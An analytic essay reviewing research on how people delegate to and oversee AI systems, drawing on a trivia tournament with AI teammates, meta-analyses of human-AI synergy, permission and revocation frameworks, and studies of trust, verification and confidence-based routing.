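Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's reputation, meaning its public record, from the trust a particular delegator places in it for a particular task. An agent can improve its reputation by accepting only easy work, so they suggest separate credentials for specific skills, similar to the overseer's table.

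Restricting permissions can limit the damage when an estimate is wrong. Under the framework, an agent doing high-stakes work gets access only when a task needs it and loses that access when the task ends. An agent that delegates part of its work can pass on only the access needed for that part. For example, B could let C read the tax clauses but not the rest of the contract or the client's email. These limits lower the cost of an error in the expected-cost rule, but they don't make the system more reliable.

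The framework would also cancel permissions along the whole chain if an agent's reputation dropped suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious. After a reversible failure, the task could go to another agent automatically, but after a serious, irreversible one, the work would stop or go to a person. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that reassigning tasks too quickly could send them back and forth between two mediocre agents, and suggest waiting periods. The threshold for cancelling access also matters, because a rule that cancelled it after any two failures in a row would cut off a 90% reliable system about once every 110 tasks, even if its reliability hadn't changed.

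## How well do people choose among AI systems, and what helps them?

Routers and bandit rules choose a system by formula, but in most firms people still decide which system to use and whether to accept its answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studies how the same people make both decisions with several unfamiliar AI systems.

### A quiz with 16 AI teammates

The University of Maryland's *Humans and AI Join Forces* describes two quiz tournaments, one in person and one online, with 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI agents. It dates the competition to June 2025, and the agents ran on models of that time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and they were strong in different subjects. The players formed nine teams and played 24 games.

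Teams took turns picking two agents as teammates. They knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and had no figures on past performance, so they relied on what they saw in earlier rounds. They still picked the agents roughly in order of merit. The rank correlation between the teams' preferences and the points the agents earned was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, where 1 is a perfect match. With only eight agents in each tournament, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as the online one about one time in seven.

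Some questions tested delegation. A moderator read clues aloud, from hard to easy, and the first player to buzz had to answer at once. An AI could also buzz, and nobody saw its answer beforehand. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong one before the end of the question lost five and shut out the rest of the team. A team that had lost faith in an agent could mute it for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

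A team may do better to keep an agent that makes many mistakes than to mute it. The agents were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes, so an average buzz earned about 10 × 0.706 − 5 × 0.294 = 5.6 points. Muting such an agent helps only if its teammates would earn more than that on the same questions.

Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting AI agents. Gor and colleagues estimate that the teams gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight, although nobody can know whether a player would have answered if the AI had stayed silent. Teams muted the agents more often on subjects where the agents were weak, such as music, and let them answer on literature and military history.

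The timing was much worse. Only 9% of mutes came at the ideal moment, 73% came too late, and 18% came too early, by 9.8 questions on average. (The paper also reports that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, but the early mutes could move the average forward by at most 0.18 × 9.8, or 1.8 questions.) Some lateness is unavoidable, because a team with perfect foresight would mute a bad agent before its first mistake, while a real team has to see a few mistakes first. So I would give more weight to the 79% than to the 9%.

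Other questions tested whether teams would adopt an agent's answer. The team first agreed on its own answer, then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of its two agents before giving a final answer. Muted agents also answered these questions, so a team that distrusted an agent's sense of when to buzz could still use its knowledge.

| Answer | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer, without AI | 42.8% |
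| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one of the three answers | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The final answers were slightly better than a perfect choice among the three would have been, because teams sometimes worked out an answer that nobody had given at first. Teams also got better at choosing. When only one of the two agents was right, teams picked it 27% of the time at the start and 75% by the end. Each round had its own theme, though, so some of this improvement may come from differences in the questions.

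The gain over the team's first answer is probably inflated, because first answers didn't count towards the score and teams had little reason to work hard on them. The question writers also designed the questions so that people and AI would have different blind spots. The best agents were right about 80% of the time, so a team that drafted one of them and always followed it might have done nearly as well.

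### Can two agreeing AIs mislead a team?

When both agents gave the same answer, teams usually followed it. The paper reports that this choice was right 100% of the time, but also that agreement on a wrong answer made teams give up a correct one more than 10% of the time.

The 100% comes from a filtered set of decisions, which leaves out every case where neither the team nor either agent had the right answer. Suppose a team with no idea of the answer follows two agreeing agents 100 times, and the agents are right 85 times. The filter removes the other 15 cases, so the team is counted as right in 85 out of 85.

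A team could still have spoiled this record by dropping a right answer for a wrong one that both agents gave, but according to the counts in the paper's appendix, this never happened. Teams gave up a right answer about 11 times, always when the two agents disagreed. In about eight of those cases, neither agent had supported the team. That is 13% of the 62 cases without such support, which is probably where the "more than 10%" comes from. The appendix therefore doesn't support the warning about agreement, but the 100% doesn't show that agreement is safe either. Models often share errors, so an overseer shouldn't rely on agreement between agents.

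In half of all cases, teams had no answer or weren't confident in one. When that happened, they adopted an AI answer 96% of the time, and the AI was right in 73% of these cases.

Teams had the most trouble when one agent repeated their own mistake and the other had the right answer. They failed to switch in 20 of 31 such cases, or 64.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 47% to 79%. These 20 cases make up about half of all the times that teams missed a correct AI answer. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but sticking with the shared answer was a good rule. The appendix implies at least 183 cases in which the team and one agent were right and the other agent disagreed, about six times as many as the 31 in which the pair was wrong and the other agent right. (The counts in this part of the appendix add up to more than the 1,440 decisions that the paper reports, so they are only a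 rough guide.)

The evidence on confidence scores is even more limited. Teams that chose between answers by comparing the agents' confidence were right only about half the time, but the appendix includes just 11 such decisions. The agents' scores also weren't on a common scale.

With nine teams, a few unusual players could have changed many of these results. Gor and colleagues also observed the teams without randomizing anything. For example, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues, but agents may have written better explanations for easier questions.

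### Why people with AI often do worse than AI alone

Most experiments have had less encouraging results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If the better of those two averaged 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, people with AI would average about 77.7.

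People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both patterns with an AI that was equally accurate at two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
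| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision. That person can improve on the AI only by overruling it in the right cases. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, then when only one of them was right, it would be the person 61% of the time with birds but only 31% of the time with hotel reviews. Someone overruling the AI on a hotel review would therefore need a good reason to think they were right in that particular case.

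The quiz teams were also less accurate than their agents, but only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AI answers. A trivia expert may also recognise an answer they couldn't recall once an agent suggests it, whereas someone reading a hotel review gets no such signal. The teams had two agents to compare and several rounds to learn about them.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn, for example by not telling them whether they had been right. Studies that gave such feedback had somewhat better results, but they may also have differed in other ways.

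The type of task also mattered. People working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and somewhat better when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The second result could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Choosing which AI system to use for a contract is a task of the first type, and drafting the contract with its help is closer to the second.

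The overall pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The AI agents may also have missed or misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

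*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) seems to contradict this, but it uses "synergy" to mean any improvement over a person working alone, while the meta-analyses use it to mean beating both the person and the AI. The study found that people's scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even when the AI was weaker than a typical person.

The same study found that people's skill at solving problems alone was only moderately correlated with their skill at working with AI. In the quiz, too, the strongest teams weren't the best at using their agents. So a firm's best contract lawyer may not be the best person to supervise its AI systems.

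### Trusting a system without letting it act

People may want one system for advice and another to act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people, whose values had been measured by questionnaire, compare three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for a presentation. The first adviser recommended the option that fit the person's values and argued from them. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

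When participants chose which adviser to ask, the third was the most popular, with 40% of choices, while the adviser that matched both the decision and the reasons got 31%. For new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, the gap between these two shifted by 13 percentage points in favour of the adviser that matched both, and no adviser was a clear favourite.

The tasks alone might not explain this shift, because participants had read the advisers' replies to the dilemmas but had to guess how the advisers would handle the new tasks. The advisers also differed in values rather than accuracy, so the study can't show whether people would pick a more reliable system for each kind of work.

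A cleaner comparison used the same six tasks for both advice and delegation. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act for them. An overseer who asks a team which AI system it prefers should therefore say whether the system will advise or act by itself.

People who trust a system highly often still want to check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science students, to watch seven short videos and inspect an answer about each. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar video, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully.

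Trust was 3 or 4 in 217 of the 392 trials, but participants kept control in 172 of these (79%), mostly by choosing to verify. They delegated fully in only 42% of trials with the highest rating, 4, and in 12% of trials with a rating of 3.

This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since at the costs given earlier it is worth reviewing even a system that is 90% reliable. But verification took these participants no effort, because they only said what they would do. They might check less if they had a pile of contracts and a deadline. They also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even after the researchers accounted for trust, which could reflect learning, habit or fatigue.

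Chiatti and colleagues propose keeping "delegation traces", which are records of how much of a task someone handed over, what they checked, and whether they took back control. The researchers haven't tested this yet, but a firm could collect much of the information from ordinary edit histories. It could then find out if a lawyer who says they verify every contract opens only half of them.

### Showing people where each system is reliable

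*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) found that an AI's errors in one prediction task changed how often people delegated an unrelated task to it. Showing a separate accuracy figure for each domain seems like an obvious remedy.

Cabrera and colleagues tested something similar with a single AI, showing some participants a description of how accurate it was on the type of case in front of them. They concluded that such descriptions can improve joint accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and rely on it where it does well. But in the gauge experiments, which involved several aids, people who received accurate figures for every aid still lost trust in the reliable ones when another failed.

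Gor and colleagues recommend a running display of each AI's successes and failures by domain, separate controls for each topic, and a common confidence scale for all systems. These are sensible ideas, but the tournament didn't test any of them.

An overseer can also use the figures for each domain to decide who should have the final say. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of hotel reviews and bird pictures, and gets the results in the table above. If people make the final decision on everything, 79.5% of the work will be right. If the AI handles the hotel reviews alone and people keep the final say on bird pictures, the figure rises to 81.5%.

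### Practising on known failures

An overseer could also train a team on old contracts that each system got wrong, giving the right answer after each one. The evidence that feedback helps is mostly indirect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that explanations were associated with better results than people or AI achieved alone when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Comparing existing studies can't show that feedback caused the difference, so the paper recommends experiments that vary people's opportunities to learn.

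This may be part of why the two meta-analyses differ on explanations. The 2024 one found no significant effect, while *AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. An explanation that persuades people to follow a stronger AI would produce such gains without helping them notice its mistakes. In the quiz, teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, although signs of sound reasoning better predicted whether the answer was right.

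If half of the practice contracts are ones that B got wrong, people may conclude that B fails half the time. The overseer should tell them that B's estimated reliability is 86% and that the practice set was chosen to show what B's failures look like.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Recording their own answer first might stop people from accepting the AI's answer without thinking. The quiz can't show whether this works, because every team had to do it. The paper cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think before accepting it. One version of the interface asked for the person's own decision first.

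Writing down an answer could have the drawback of making people more committed to it. Quiz teams that were wrong but confident missed a correct AI answer 17% of the time, compared with 1% for unsure teams, but these figures don't show whether writing an answer down made teams more committed to it.

The record is useful even if it doesn't improve decisions, because it lets the overseer track the person's performance as well as each system's, and see whether the person's changes of mind help. If a lawyer changes their answer on 20 contracts after seeing B's review, and 14 of the changes fix a mistake while two introduce one, the lawyer is using B well. Doing every contract twice would cancel most of the time saved, so a small random sample makes more sense.

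### Letting software decide who does what

Software can also divide the work between people and AI. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In those three, the combination did better on average than either alone (g = 0.22), but the 95% interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 update also found better results in studies with some division of labour. Those studies may have differed in other ways, so the researchers treat this as an idea to test.

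*Prescribing Partnership* (Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a larger benefit from a system that delegated clinical coding, which means assigning standard codes to medical records. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of assigned codes that were correct with the share of correct codes that were found, was 0.82, compared with 0.74 in the comparison condition. People's effort fell by 45%.

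Results were much weaker in *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which used 1,886 questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right. Sending questions to people when the AI's confidence was low raised this to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect assignment would have reached 77.8%. Routing by confidence achieved less than a twentieth of that gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

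In the study, people also saw the AI's two best answers on questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone got 37.7% on the same questions. People had mostly learned to accept its correct suggestions rather than catch its mistakes, so an overseer could have used the AI's answers without paying anyone to review them and done almost as well.
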